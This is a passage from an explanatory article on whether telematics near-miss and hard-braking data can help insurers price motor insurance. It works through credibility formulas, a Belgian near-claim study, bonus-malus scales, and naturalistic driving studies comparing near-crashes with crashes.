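The standard model gives each driver a latent risk U, the driver's true claim rate relative to what the rating factors predict. Nobody observes U, but its average over the portfolio is 1. If the base rate is λ claims a year, the number of claims in t years follows a Poisson distribution with mean λtU. Before seeing any record, the insurer describes its uncertainty about U with a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities. With mean 1 and variance v, its density is proportional to

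u^(1/v − 1) × e^(−u/v).

The Poisson chance of n claims in t years, as a function of u, is proportional to u^n × e^(−λtu). Multiplying the two gives the updated distribution:

u^(1/v + n − 1) × e^(−(1/v + λt)u).

This is another gamma distribution, and its mean is the insurer's new estimate:

estimated relative claim rate = (1/v + n) / (1/v + λt).

With a variance of 1 and a base rate of 0.05 claims a year, the formula becomes (1 + n)/(1 + 0.05t). One clean year lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.95, and ten clean years lower it to 0.67. One claim in the first year raises it to only 1.90, although that driver has had 20 times the expected number of claims. The estimate is a weighted average of the driver's record and the group's average of 1. The driver's record gets a weight of 4.8% after one year, a third after ten years, and half after 20.

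The estimate depends heavily on the variance, because the more alike the drivers in a class are, the more likely a claim is to be bad luck. A variance of 1 is high for drivers whom the insurer has already sorted by rating factors. In the Canadian data that Duval and colleagues used, the variance left between vehicles was about 0.29. With that value, and still 0.05 claims a year, a claim in the first year raises the estimate only to 1.27, and ten years without a claim lower it to 0.87.

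### A second latent risk

Insurers have long had to combine different kinds of records, for instance when one customer holds several policies. *Multivariate Latent Risk* (Guillen and Nielsen, 2008) extends the usual credibility model to customers with claims in more than one line of business, giving each line its own latent risk. A telematics insurer can use the same model with near-misses as the second line.

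Each driver then has a latent risk V for near-misses as well as the latent risk U for claims. Suppose that both have mean 1 and variance 1, that the correlation between them is r, and that the average driver has 20 near-misses a year. The best straight-line estimate of U from one year's near-miss count M has a slope equal to the covariance of U and M divided by the variance of M. The covariance is 20r. The variance is 20 + 400 = 420, where the 20 comes from chance and the 400 from real differences between drivers. The estimate is therefore

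estimated relative claim rate = 1 + (20r/420) × (M − 20).

For a driver with 40 near-misses, twice the normal count, the estimated claim rate is 1 + 0.95r times the average, or about 1.29 times if r is 0.3. The 0.95 allows for chance in a single year's count and would approach 1 with more data. More near-miss data would not change r, which allows for the loose connection between near-misses and claims.

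The same method can use the claims record and the near-miss count together. With r at 0.3, one year of data gives these estimates:

| Record for the year | No near-misses | 20 near-misses | 40 near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.23 |
| One claim | 1.56 | 1.83 | 2.10 |

If an insurer calculated the two corrections separately and multiplied them, it would charge a driver with a claim and 40 near-misses 1.90 × 1.29 = 2.45 times the base price. The joint estimate is only 2.10, because the claim and the near-misses are partly evidence of the same thing.

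### The limit on near-miss data

Suppose the insurer could record near-misses for ever, so that it knew V exactly. The best straight-line estimate of U would then be 1 + r(V − 1). The variance of this estimate is r² times the variance of U, and the rest remains:

share of the variance in claim risk left unexplained = 1 − r².

If r is 0.3, unlimited near-miss data explain 9% of the variance in claim risk between drivers. One year of data explains 8.6%, so nearly all the benefit comes in the first year. Duval and colleagues likewise found that recording more than about three months of driving hardly helped.

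A claims record has no such ceiling if the driver's risk stays the same, but it accumulates very slowly. In the model above, t years of claims explain a share 0.05t/(1 + 0.05t) of the variance. Setting this share equal to the ceiling for near-miss data gives the number of years of claims needed to match unlimited near-miss data.

| Correlation r | Most that near-misses can explain | Years of claims record that explain as much |
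|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 7 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 19 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 85 |

Near-misses can therefore be a minor supplement to claims or more informative than a lifetime of them, depending almost entirely on r. If claim risk rises along a curve as near-misses increase, a curved formula can predict it somewhat better than the straight line. The limit still applies, but r is then the correlation between claim risk and the best prediction from the near-miss rate. Several different signals together can also correlate more strongly with claim risk than any one of them, so an insurer may gain more from a new kind of signal than from another year of the old one.

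The insurer needs real claims to estimate the correlation r. Near-miss records show how often near-misses happen and how much their rate varies between drivers, but they contain no information about U. The insurer has to check whether drivers with more near-misses also have more claims, and that relation is weak in the raw counts. If r is 0.3, the correlation between one year's claims and one year's near-misses is only about 0.06, because chance accounts for nearly all the variation in claim counts. Even if both variances were known exactly, a one-year study of 3,000 drivers would estimate r with a standard error of about 0.09 or more. An estimate of 0.3 would be compatible with true values from about 0.13 to 0.47, and with a ceiling from 2% to 22%. Recording the same drivers' braking more precisely would hardly narrow that range.

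### Evidence that arrives after the contract starts

Denuit, Guillen and Trufin (2019) argue in *Multivariate credibility modelling for usage-based motor insurance pricing with behavioural data* that driving data should update the price through credibility. Most studies of driving scores instead put driving data into a regression next to age and vehicle type. An insurer knows a customer's age when it sets the first premium, but it collects driving data only while the contract is running, just as it learns about claims. They therefore model driving data and claims jointly, as outcomes that both depend on the driver.

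The difference matters because customers have very different amounts of data. A new customer has none, and someone who seldom drives has little. In the example above, a driver with four near-misses in the first tenth of a year and a driver with 40 in a full year both have twice the normal rate. An insurer using a regression on the rate would charge them the same. The credibility estimate gives the first driver's count a weight of two thirds, so with r at 0.3 the estimates are 1.20 and 1.29. For a customer with no record, the formula returns the group average, so the insurer doesn't need to invent a value for the missing factor.

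Yanez, Guillén and Nielsen (2024), in *Weekly dynamic motor insurance ratemaking with a telematics signals bonus-malus score*, note that the numerical example in the 2019 paper used distance driven in risky conditions, such as at night, as its signal. The model had to treat those distances as whole-number counts. Corradin, Denuit and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Modeling of Claim Frequencies and Behavioral Signals in Motor Insurance*, removed that restriction, so a signal can also be a proportion or a continuous measurement. Neither version requires the signal to be a near-miss. Night driving has its own r, which could be higher or lower than hard braking's.

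### An estimate from Belgium

*Bivariate Poisson Credibility Model and Bonus-Malus Scale for Claim and Near-Claim Events* (Simon, Trufin and Denuit, 2023) uses claims and near-misses for the same drivers over the same period, which made it possible to estimate the correlation between them. The data come from a Belgian insurer's liability policies between January 2017 and July 2019. Telematics devices logged about 309 million events, including cornering, braking, acceleration and speeding. To decide which of these to call "near-claims", the researchers first compared policyholders with and without an at-fault claim and found a clear difference only in braking.

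They then set the threshold at a deceleration of 0.8 g, a loss of about 28 km/h in one second, because earlier research gives it as a cautious figure for the hardest braking that every car can achieve in an emergency. Only about one in 2,200 of the recorded braking events was that hard. The 2017 and 2018 data, which they used to fit the model, contain 29,167 near-claims and 1,111 at-fault claims over 259 million kilometres, or one near-claim every 8,900 km and 26 for every at-fault claim. At that rate, someone who drives 15,000 km a year would have fewer than two near-claims in a year, far fewer than the 20 in the example above.

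Simon and colleagues first predicted claims and near-claims from ordinary rating factors, with distance as the exposure, using gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Vehicle make and the main driver's age were the two most important factors for both. They then gave each driver one latent risk for claims and one for near-claims to capture what the factors had missed, and assumed that the logarithms of these risks are jointly normal. The estimated standard deviations were 0.719 for claims and 0.735 for near-claims, and the correlation was 0.54.

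That correlation is between the logarithms of the two risks. For the relative rates themselves, the lognormal formula gives

r = (e^(0.54 × 0.719 × 0.735) − 1) / √((e^(0.719²) − 1) × (e^(0.735²) − 1)) ≈ 0.48.

Near-claims can then explain at most 0.48², or 23%, of the variance in claim risk, so even unlimited near-claim data would leave about 77% unexplained. The curved formula that suits this model lowers the unexplained share only to 76%. For someone who drives 15,000 km a year, perfect knowledge of the near-claim rate would be as informative as about seven years of claims records, which is useful for an insurer whose customers have been with it for two years. The Belgian result is also more encouraging than the Spanish near-miss study by Guillen and colleagues, which could not test whether near-misses add information once the insurer knows the distance driven. The Belgian model counts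 both claims and near-claims per kilometre, so the correlation between them is not just due to some people driving more.

The correlation of 0.48 warrants caution because the study gives no standard error for it, and 1,111 claims don't seem to be enough to estimate the other parameters very precisely. The first fitting step implied a variance of 0.47 for relative claim risk, while the final step implied 0.68.

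The other reason is that a crash may itself count as a near-claim. More than half of the days with a claim included a harsh deceleration. In two examples that Simon and colleagues plot, the deceleration came an hour or two before the time the customer declared, and they take it to be the moment of the crash. The paper describes no step that removes such events from the near-claim count. According to the fitted model, drivers with an at-fault claim have a near-claim rate that is on average a third higher than the rating factors predict, which is about 0.6 extra near-claims a year at 15,000 km a year. If half of all crashes added one near-claim each, they would account for most of this excess in a driver observed for one year and a bit under half in a driver observed for two. Some of the decelerations on claim days may have been below 0.8 g, so the real effect could be much smaller. Counting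 crashes as near-claims can only have raised the estimate, and refitting the model without the hours around each claim would show by how much.

### Putting near-misses into a bonus-malus scale

Insurers rarely apply a credibility formula to customers directly. Many use a bonus-malus scale, a series of price levels on which a customer moves down after a period without claims and up after a claim. Each level has its own relativity, the factor by which the base premium is multiplied. Customers can follow such a scale much more easily than a formula with integrals.

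Simon and colleagues start from a simple version with six levels. New customers enter at level 5 and pay the full base premium. Each year without an at-fault claim moves them down one level, and any claim sends them back to the top. In the new version, customers move down only after a year with neither a claim nor a near-claim. If they have a near-claim but no claim, they stay on the same level. Simon and colleagues thought penalising drivers for near-claims would be difficult in practice, so a near-claim only delays a discount.

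They calculated the relativities from the share of customers who would be on each level in the long run and those customers' average claim risk.

| Level | Claims only: price | Claims only: share of customers | With near-claims: price | With near-claims: share of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 6% | 100% | 24% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 86% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| 2 | 88% | 4% | 77% | 5% |
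| 1 | 85% | 4% | 74% | 4% |
| 0 | 63% | 75% | 55% | 53% |

The largest discount rises from 37% to 45%. (The paper's text gives the first figure as about 33%, but its table implies 37%.) These discounts are relative to the top level, not the average customer. Customers on the bottom level have an estimated claim risk of 0.89 times the average under the old scale and 0.77 times under the new one. The old scale groups three quarters of customers together and barely distinguishes them, while the new one separates some of them.

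These figures imply that the claims-only scale captures about 5% of the variance in claim risk that the rating factors missed, and the scale that includes near-claims captures about 10%. Even with near-claims, about nine tenths of that variance is still unexplained. A six-level scale also discards information, because it treats one near-claim in a year the same as five.

The scale also disadvantages people who drive a lot, because it counts years rather than kilometres. With average driving, someone who covers 5,000 km a year has a 57% chance of a year without a near-claim, while someone who covers 15,000 km has an 18% chance. The second driver will usually take much longer to earn the discount, even though the base premium already charges for distance. An insurer could avoid this by requiring a set distance without a near-claim instead of a year.

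The full credibility model, which the scale simplifies, takes into account each driver's expected number of events. Simon and colleagues compared four driver profiles with low or high predicted rates of claims and near-claims. The price rises most for a driver with low predicted rates who then has two claims and five near-claims, because that record is the most surprising. It falls most for a driver with high predicted rates who has no claims or near-claims.

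### Updating the price every week

Yanez and colleagues take the idea further and recalculate the premium every week. They use the data from the Spanish near-miss study, which had no claims in the telematics period. They report 49 at-fault claims in the drivers' earlier records, six of them from one driver. That total is at the low end of the range consistent with the near-miss study's averages.

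Each driver has a score that starts at zero and stays between a lower and an upper limit. It drops by one point after a week without a severe braking event and rises by a fixed amount for each such event. The score is used to predict how many severe events the driver will have next week, and a second model uses that prediction to estimate the claim rate. The insurer charges a price based on that estimate at the start of the week. At the end of the week, it recalculates the price with the actual number of events and adds or subtracts the difference on the next bill. Yanez and colleagues also built a version for severe acceleration.

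Yanez and colleagues compared the score with the Poisson-gamma formula from the start of this section, applied to severe events instead of claims. The score fitted better because a driver can have one terrible week and then return to normal. About 95% of weeks had no severe braking, but a few had more than 15 events. The Poisson-gamma formula counts the fifteenth event as much as the first, while the best-fitting score reached its upper limit after only two or three. The results were less clear when the researchers tested the models on drivers they had held back. For braking, adding the score improved predictions of future events in three of five test groups, and in a fourth for only one version of the model. For acceleration, it helped in two.

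The second model therefore has to learn from the old claims. Yanez and colleagues first smooth each driver's past claim rate with the credibility formula, then assign the result to every week of that driver's telematics record. They also treat each week as if it were as long as the whole claims history. They acknowledge that these are strong assumptions. Severe braking is statistically significant in this model whether predicted or actual counts are used, but the repeated claims records overstate the significance, as they did in the earlier study.

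The study doesn't estimate r either. It uses the predicted signals as an input to the claims model but doesn't model the joint distribution of signals and claims, and 49 claims would be too few to estimate a correlation with any precision. Of these near-miss studies, only the Belgian one estimates r.

Yanez and colleagues track the weekly bills of two new customers over eight weeks. Both have 4,000 cc cars and would ordinarily pay €1.90 a week. One has four severe events, and that driver's bill jumps after each bad week and falls again soon after the driving improves. The other has none and reaches the lowest possible score by the third week, but that score lowers the weekly premium by less than one cent. Since nearly all weeks pass without severe braking, another such week is very weak evidence that someone is safer than average. A scheme built on rare signals can therefore raise the price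 quickly for a few drivers, but it can offer the rest almost no discount.

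## Do near-misses have the same causes as crashes?

An insurer can learn more from near-misses the more strongly they correlate with claims, and the usual explanation for such a correlation is that both have the same causes. A driver who looks down at a phone will sometimes brake just in time and sometimes hit the car in front. To rank drivers, an insurer only needs to know that people with more near-misses also tend to have more crashes, whatever the reason. But to find out what causes crashes, or which habit a driver should change, it also needs to know that whatever raises the risk of a near-miss raises the risk of a crash by about as much.

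### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that minor and serious events share causes goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an industrial safety engineer of the mid-20th century. In its usual form, Heinrich's triangle has 29 minor injuries and 300 unsafe acts for every major injury. These ratios show only that serious accidents are rarer than minor ones. In 1941 Heinrich made the stronger claim that the main causes of accidents without injury are usually identical to those of major injuries. If so, a factory could prevent deaths by preventing cuts and stumbles. *The Heterogeneity Principle*, by Knipling and af Wåhlberg, quotes this claim and disputes it.

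The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book conceded that severe accidents might arise from different circumstances than minor ones. Knipling and af Wåhlberg also cite later safety specialists who doubt the original claim. Fred Manuele described industrial programmes that reduced minor injuries far more than major ones. Andrew Hale thought Heinrich could be right about some hazards and wrong about others, and advised assuming that the causes differ until someone shows otherwise.

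*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which minor injuries and deaths have different causes. In one workplace, a machine often injures people's hands, and objects occasionally fall from the roof and kill someone. Hand injuries are much more common than deaths, but putting a guard on the machine would not prevent the deaths. Even so, a company with many factories might find that the badly run ones have more of both. It could then use hand injuries to rank its factories by risk, but not to find out what causes the deaths.

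Guo and colleagues set two conditions for near-crashes to be a good surrogate for crashes in traffic research. Near-crashes must have the same or similar causes as crashes, and the frequencies of the two must be strongly associated under different circumstances. Their definition of a near-crash is stricter than an insurer's definition of a near-miss, because it only includes events where someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash.

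### What the 100-Car study found

Guo and colleagues checked both conditions with data from the 100-Car study, a naturalistic driving study that recorded volunteers' ordinary driving with cameras and sensors. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute equipped 100 cars in the Washington, D.C., area and recorded them for 12 to 13 months. Software flagged moments such as braking at 0.6 g or more, and staff then watched the video. They counted any contact with measurable force as a crash, and found 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Only five of the crashes led to a police report of an injury or an inflated airbag, while 36 were light contacts or tyre strikes.

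The most obvious difference was how often drivers reacted at the last moment, which they did in 45 of 68 crashes (66%) and 723 of 760 near-crashes (95%). When the danger was a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only five of 14 crashes. The gap is partly due to definition, because an event counts as a near-crash only if somebody makes a rapid manoeuvre.

Crashes and near-crashes looked fairly similar. Guo and colleagues counted how many of six factors, including distraction, bad weather and poor light, were present in each event. Crashes averaged 2.04 and near-crashes 2.14. For conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the averages were 2.93 and 2.27, a statistically significant difference. The researchers found no contributing factor that appeared only in crashes, and concluded that there was no evidence of different causes. This is rather weak support for shared causes because,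 as they acknowledge, 69 crashes are too few to reveal moderate differences. Counting factors is also a poor test, because a crash on ice in the dark and a near-crash in dense traffic with a distracted driver both have two.

They also report that the numbers of crashes and near-crashes are almost perfectly correlated across weather conditions, with an R² of 0.99. But 54 of the 69 crashes and about four fifths of the near-crashes happened in clear weather, mainly because that is when most driving happens. Almost any two kinds of event on the road would show this pattern, so we can learn little about risk from it.

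### Why adding near-crashes lowers the estimates

More informative is a direct comparison of the conclusions that researchers would draw with and without near-crashes. Guo and colleagues used odds ratios for this. They took about 17,000 random six-second stretches of ordinary driving as a baseline. If a factor is present in A crashes and absent in B, and present in C baseline stretches and absent in D, then

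odds ratio = (A × D) / (B × C).

An odds ratio of 1 means the factor is as common in crashes as in ordinary driving. For a rare event such as a crash, an odds ratio of 3 means roughly three times the risk.

Suppose every crash is matched by λ near-crashes, both with the factor and without it. Adding the near-crashes changes A to A(1 + λ) and B to B(1 + λ). The (1 + λ) terms cancel, so the odds ratio stays the same, but the extra events make the estimate more precise. In a made-up example by Guo and colleagues, drivers are distracted in 10 of 15 crashes and 50 of 150 baseline stretches, which gives an odds ratio of 4 and a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 12. Adding three near-crashes per crash, with or without distraction, leaves the odds ratio at 4 but narrows the interval to between 2.1 and 7.5.

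If the ratio is not constant, the terms no longer cancel. With λ₁ near-crashes per crash when the factor is present and λ₀ when it is absent,

combined odds ratio = odds ratio from crashes × (1 + λ₁) / (1 + λ₀).

In the same example, if there are 1.5 near-crashes for every crash when drivers are distracted and six when they are not, the combined estimate falls to 1.43 and is no longer statistically significant, so an analyst who combined near-crashes with crashes would miss a real danger.

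The actual data show a milder version of this problem. The last two columns follow from the counts that Guo and colleagues published.

| Factor | Odds ratio, crashes only (95% interval) | Odds ratio, near-crashes added (95% interval) | Near-crashes per crash, factor present | Near-crashes per crash, factor absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94–12.87) | 4.32 (3.48–5.36) | 6.9 | 12.1 |
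| Complex distraction | 5.58 (2.23–13.98) | 4.29 (3.11–5.91) | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Road not dry | 3.11 (1.81–5.33) | 1.56 (1.28–1.90) | 5.9 | 12.8 |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89–3.63) | 1.12 (0.87–1.44) | 6.9 | 11.6 |
| Not daylight | 1.40 (0.86–2.28) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) | 10.0 | 11.7 |

Adding near-crashes narrowed every interval and lowered every odds ratio. All five factors were associated with fewer near-crashes per crash. Guo and colleagues suggest that poor conditions leave less room for mistakes, so an error that would cause only a near-crash on a dry road causes a crash on ice. The narrower intervals can mislead because more than 90% of the combined events are near-crashes, so the estimates mainly measure near-crash risk, which differs slightly from crash risk. For roads that are not dry, the combined interval ends at 1.90, well below the 3.11 from crashes alone.

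Guo and colleagues treat the combined odds ratio as a lower bound on the true one, and therefore as a safe basis for identifying dangerous factors. That holds for the five factors in the table but not for traffic density, judging by their own figures. Free-flowing traffic had 41 crashes and 244 near-crashes, or 6.0 near-crashes per crash, while denser traffic had 28 crashes and 517 near-crashes, or 18.5 per crash. By the formula above, adding near-crashes would multiply the odds ratio for dense traffic by (1 + 18.5)/(1 + 6.0), or about 2.8, and so exaggerate the danger of driving in it. An insurer that scored drivers on near-crashes would tend to overcharge a city commuter relative to someone who drives the same distance on empty roads, unless it also allowed for where people drive.

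### The crashes that near-crashes miss

In his 2015 paper *Naturalistic Driving Events*, truck safety specialist Ronald Knipling used the same data to argue that near-crashes are not a valid basis for studying the causes of serious crashes. He was mainly criticising studies of how long truck drivers should be allowed to work, which combine hard braking, swerves, lane departures and other recorded incidents into one category called safety-critical events. He objects that researchers choose the event types and thresholds themselves, so the mix need not resemble the mix of actual crashes. In one large truck study, only four of 2,197 such events were crashes of any kind.

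One of his figures covers what set off each event in the 100-Car study, such as an object in the road or a car ahead slowing down. Across 54 categories of these precipitating factors, the numbers of crashes and near-crashes had a correlation of only 0.18. The published counts do give 0.18, but this figure is less informative than it looks because it depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the events. One category, in which a vehicle ahead was decelerating, contains 175 near-crashes and no crashes, and the correlation rises to 0.41 without it. Two neighbouring categories, for vehicles ahead that had stopped briefly or for longer, contain 15 crashes and 131 near-crashes. Merging all three categories raises the correlation to 0.65. The 0.99 correlation for weather also depends heavily on how the events are divided.

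Knipling's comparison of crash types is harder to dismiss. Only one vehicle was moving in 37 of 69 crashes (54%), including those with parked cars and objects. The same was true of 59 of 761 near-crashes (8%). Many of these crashes were trivial, since 25 of the 37 were light contacts or tyre strikes, but excluding all such events still leaves 12 single-vehicle cases among 33 crashes (36%). *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, a separate statistical analysis, also found a severe discrepancy in the 100-Car data, in near-crashes where the driver would have hit a vehicle from behind.

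The imbalance matters because single-vehicle crashes have different causes from multi-vehicle crashes. Knipling and af Wåhlberg compared two large US investigations of crash causes, one covering trucks and the other motor vehicles in general. They sorted at-fault crashes by the main reason, such as falling asleep, speeding or failing to notice something. Within each investigation, the pattern of reasons for single-vehicle crashes correlated negatively with the pattern for multi-vehicle crashes (−0.15 for trucks and −0.35 for vehicles in general). Between the two investigations, the patterns for the same type of crash correlated positively (0.67 and 0.75). A set of near-crashes that mostly involves other vehicles will therefore give too little weight to the causes of single-vehicle crashes.

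Sleep is Knipling's main example. In a study of 915 truck events, a sleeping truck driver was the main cause of only one, compared with 3.8% of serious truck crashes. In another study, of 3,270 events, safety-critical events were 1.9 times as likely when observers rated drivers as less fatigued. Such data would make tired truck drivers look safer than alert ones, which makes sense if the method mostly detects evasive manoeuvres, because drivers have to be awake to swerve.

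The car data do not show this reversal. From the counts behind the table above, near-crashes alone give an odds ratio of about 4.1 for drowsiness, below the 7.1 for crashes but clearly above 1. One likely reason is that the 100-Car near-crashes exclude the milder incidents that make up most truck datasets. Drowsy drivers may also still react, though late and hard, whereas a driver who is asleep does not react at all. Knipling's truck figures are a good reason not to pool all recorded events, but they don't show that every kind of near-crash is misleading about fatigue.

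### Is a failure to react a cause?

Guo and colleagues define causes as whatever creates the danger, such as drowsiness or a wet road. They think the driver's last response determines only the outcome, so they do not count the difference in drivers' reactions as evidence of different causes. Knipling replies that crash investigators routinely treat a missing or faulty response as the cause. Errors such as falling asleep, failing to notice a threat and steering too sharply accounted for 65% of the known driver errors in the truck investigation and 63% in the general one.

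This disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how drivers are ranked. Suppose two drivers each get into ten dangerous situations, and one avoids a crash 95% of the time and the other 80%. On average, the first will have 0.5 crashes and 9.5 near-crashes, and the second two crashes and eight near-crashes. The second driver crashes four times as often, but a score based on near-crashes would rate that driver as slightly safer.

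Something similar happens with older drivers. *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) counted near-crashes in which the driver was at fault, using data from the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2). SHRP 2 was a much larger successor to the 100-Car study and recorded more than 3,500 drivers over 30 million miles.

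| Age | Crashes per million miles | Near-crashes per million miles | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 23.5 | 185.2 | 7.9 |
| 20–24 | 17.9 | 156.8 | 8.8 |
| 35–54 | 3.9 | 103.2 | 26 |
| 70 and over | 23.1 | 73.0 | 3.2 |

Near-crash rates rank the three younger age groups correctly but make drivers over 70 look safest, although those drivers crashed about six times as often per mile as middle-aged drivers. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the middle-aged group had only about 22 crashes and the paper gives little detail on how the older drivers' crashes were selected. (The paper reports 24.5 near-crashes per crash for ages 35 to 54, but its own rates imply about 26.)

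Slower reactions are a plausible reason. In near-crashes with a vehicle ahead, drivers over 70 braked later and harder than those aged 20 to 24, starting on average 3.0 seconds from a collision rather than 4.2. Seacrist and colleagues conclude that near-crashes may be a valid substitute for serious crashes among young drivers but not among older ones. An insurer that already uses age as a rating factor would avoid most of this error. But drivers of the same age also differ in how well they react, and an insurer cannot tell from near-crash counts alone whether a driver rarely gets into danger or often fails to get out of it.

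The SHRP 2 data on what happens before drivers react give more support to Guo and colleagues. Seacrist and colleagues found that drivers were busy with something else, such as a phone, a passenger or food, about equally often before crashes and near-crashes. They found evasive manoeuvres far more often in near-crashes, but note that the way near-crashes were detected could entirely explain this. Another analysis used regression to try to distinguish crashes from near-crashes in SHRP 2. It found that the main differences were what the driver was doing just before the event and which evasive manoeuvre followed. The car's movements before the danger arose did not predict whether there would be a crash. This suggests that an accelerometer can register that something went wrong but gives little advance indication of whether it will end in a crash.

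### Ranking drivers

Knipling accepts that a driver's rate of near-misses can help predict their crash rate, particularly for minor crashes. But he adds that one trait, such as a tendency to speed, could produce most of this relationship, which would then reveal little about the causes of crashes in general. This hardly matters to an insurer that only wants to set a price.

His evidence for the concession is a figure from Guo and colleagues, which he describes as a modest correlation of 0.21 between crashes and near-crashes. It is actually a coefficient in a Poisson regression on 234 drivers:

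log(expected crashes) = −2.31 + 0.21 × near-crashes.

Each additional near-crash is therefore associated with e^0.21 = 1.23 times as many crashes. The coefficient's standard error of 0.04 implies a 95% interval of about 1.14 to 1.33 for this ratio. The expected number of crashes over the study is 0.10 for a driver with no near-crashes and 0.28 for a driver with five. Unlike a correlation, the coefficient depends on the unit of measurement. It would be 2.1 if the model counted near-crashes in tens, so it can't show whether the relationship is modest or strong, or serve as the r that limits what an insurer can learn from near-misses.

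The more serious problem is that the regression does not adjust for distance. Besides the 109 main drivers, the data include relatives and friends who occasionally borrowed the cars. Someone who drove for a few hours would probably have had neither a crash nor a near-crash, because they had far fewer chances of either than someone who commuted all year. Part of the 1.23 must therefore reflect how much people drove, which an insurer can measure directly. The Belgian study by Simon and colleagues avoids this problem by counting events per kilometre.

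A ranking stays valid longer for some drivers than for others. In *Variability in Crash/Near-Crash Risk Among Novice Drivers*, Guo, Simons-Morton and colleagues (2013) followed newly licensed teenagers for 18 months and divided them into three groups by their rates of crashes and near-crashes. The high-risk group's rate stayed high throughout. The moderate-risk group's rate started at 8.8 events per 10,000 km, fell to 0.8 in the fourth quarter and rose to 3.2 in the fifth. An insurer could therefore learn something lasting about the riskiest beginners from a few months of data, but it would overcharge many of the others unless it kept updating their scores.

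A weakness of many driver-level studies is that they predict crashes and near-crashes together. One analysis of the 100-Car drivers grouped them by their combined rate and put about 6% in a high-risk group, which averaged 3.95 events per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.39 for the 84% at low risk. A model using age, personality and the rate of milder incidents identified the high-risk drivers very well, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But about 92% of the crashes and near-crashes in these data are near-crashes, so leaving out the crashes would hardly change the result. It mostly shows that drivers with many mild incidents also have many near-crashes.

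Engström, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics*, came closer to what an insurer needs by trying to predict which of 2,458 SHRP 2 drivers would be involved in crashes and near-crashes. They used driving style, demographic data and past behaviour. Their models predicted crashes and near-crashes together fairly well, but were less successful for crashes alone. Chance probably explains part of this difference, since crashes are rarer. Still, a model that predicts the combined outcome well may not predict crashes well.

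Hard manoeuvres recorded before a crash are more convincing evidence, because the crash itself cannot add to the count. *Measuring Risky Driving Behavior Using an mHealth Smartphone App* (Freidlin, Dave and colleagues, 2018) summarises earlier research of this kind on teenagers. Young drivers had four to five times as many hard stops, rapid starts and sharp turns as adults, and the rate of these events was associated with the likelihood of a later crash. This supports using accelerometer data to rank beginners by risk. It does not show that hard turns cause the crashes, since a teenager who turns sharply may also drive too fast or pay less attention.

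### Severe near-crashes and extreme crashes

The answer may also depend on which near-crashes are compared with which crashes. Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite an estimate that drivers were drowsy in 3% of crashes without injury, 8% of crashes with injury and 15% of fatal crashes. In South Australia, extreme or illegal behaviour played a part in 66% of fatal crashes but only 18% of others. They also cite a US government estimate that the 22% of crashes with injuries or deaths account for 91% of the total harm. A surrogate that works for minor crashes could therefore miss many of the causes of the crashes that do the most harm.

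By type, near-crashes look more like fairly severe crashes than like minor contacts, many of which are kerb strikes. In the 100-Car study, 59% of near-crashes were conflicts with a vehicle directly ahead or behind. In SHRP 2, according to figures that Knipling and af Wåhlberg take from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, rear-end crashes made up 54% of the 98 most severe crashes and 12% of the 597 minor contacts. Cars leaving the road made up 12% of the severe crashes and 64% of the minor ones. The resemblance may not extend to fatal crashes, since single-vehicle crashes are more common among the most serious crashes in US national data.

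Researchers have begun to rate near-crashes by severity. This is difficult because a near-crash has no impact, injury or damage to measure, and people who watch the same event can disagree about how dangerous it was. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) describes a rating procedure intended to reduce differences between observers. General Motors and the insurer State Farm helped fund McClafferty and Walker's research centre.

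The most recent test, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), appeared in July from the same centre at Virginia Tech. Researchers manually rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2 and compared them with ordinary driving and with crashes at four levels of severity. They also used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to test how well various factors predicted severity. They concluded that near-crashes are a valid and practical substitute for crashes when studying moderate and severe events, but that extreme crashes need more research. This supports using near-crashes to find the causes of moderate and severe crashes. It is less relevant to ranking drivers, because the study compares events and does not test whether people with more severe near-crashes go on to crash more.

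Insurers would also have trouble applying this result, because they rarely have video. In the 100-Car study, staff reviewed video of more than 110,000 moments that the software had flagged, and only 830 of them, or about one in 130, were crashes or near-crashes. The researchers had set the thresholds low to avoid missing events, and a higher threshold, such as the 0.8 g in the Belgian study, would produce fewer false alarms. But insurers cannot tell from braking force alone whether a driver was about to hit a child or had noticed a red light late, and they would miss a drowsy driver who drifted across the centre line and back without braking.

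## Can a crash rate be calculated from near-misses?

Researchers can convert a count of near-misses into an expected number of crashes only if they know the ratio between the two from crash data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a dataset, offers a way to estimate crash rates without crash data. Engineers use it to estimate the chance of a flood or storm worse than any on record. Traffic researchers use it by placing near-misses and crashes on one scale of closeness and calculating how often traffic should reach the end of the scale, which is a crash.

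### From close encounters to crashes

The method needs a number for how close each encounter came to a crash. One measure is time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their speed and direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. At junctions, researchers often use post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another on a crossing path reaching it. Both measures reach zero in a crash.

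Researchers choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep the smallest value from every encounter that came closer than that. If the threshold is strict enough, theory predicts that the amounts by which encounters pass it will approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, almost regardless of how encounters in general are distributed. For an encounter that has passed the threshold, the chance that it comes at least y seconds closer is

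P(Y > y) = (1 + s × y/σ)^(−1/s).

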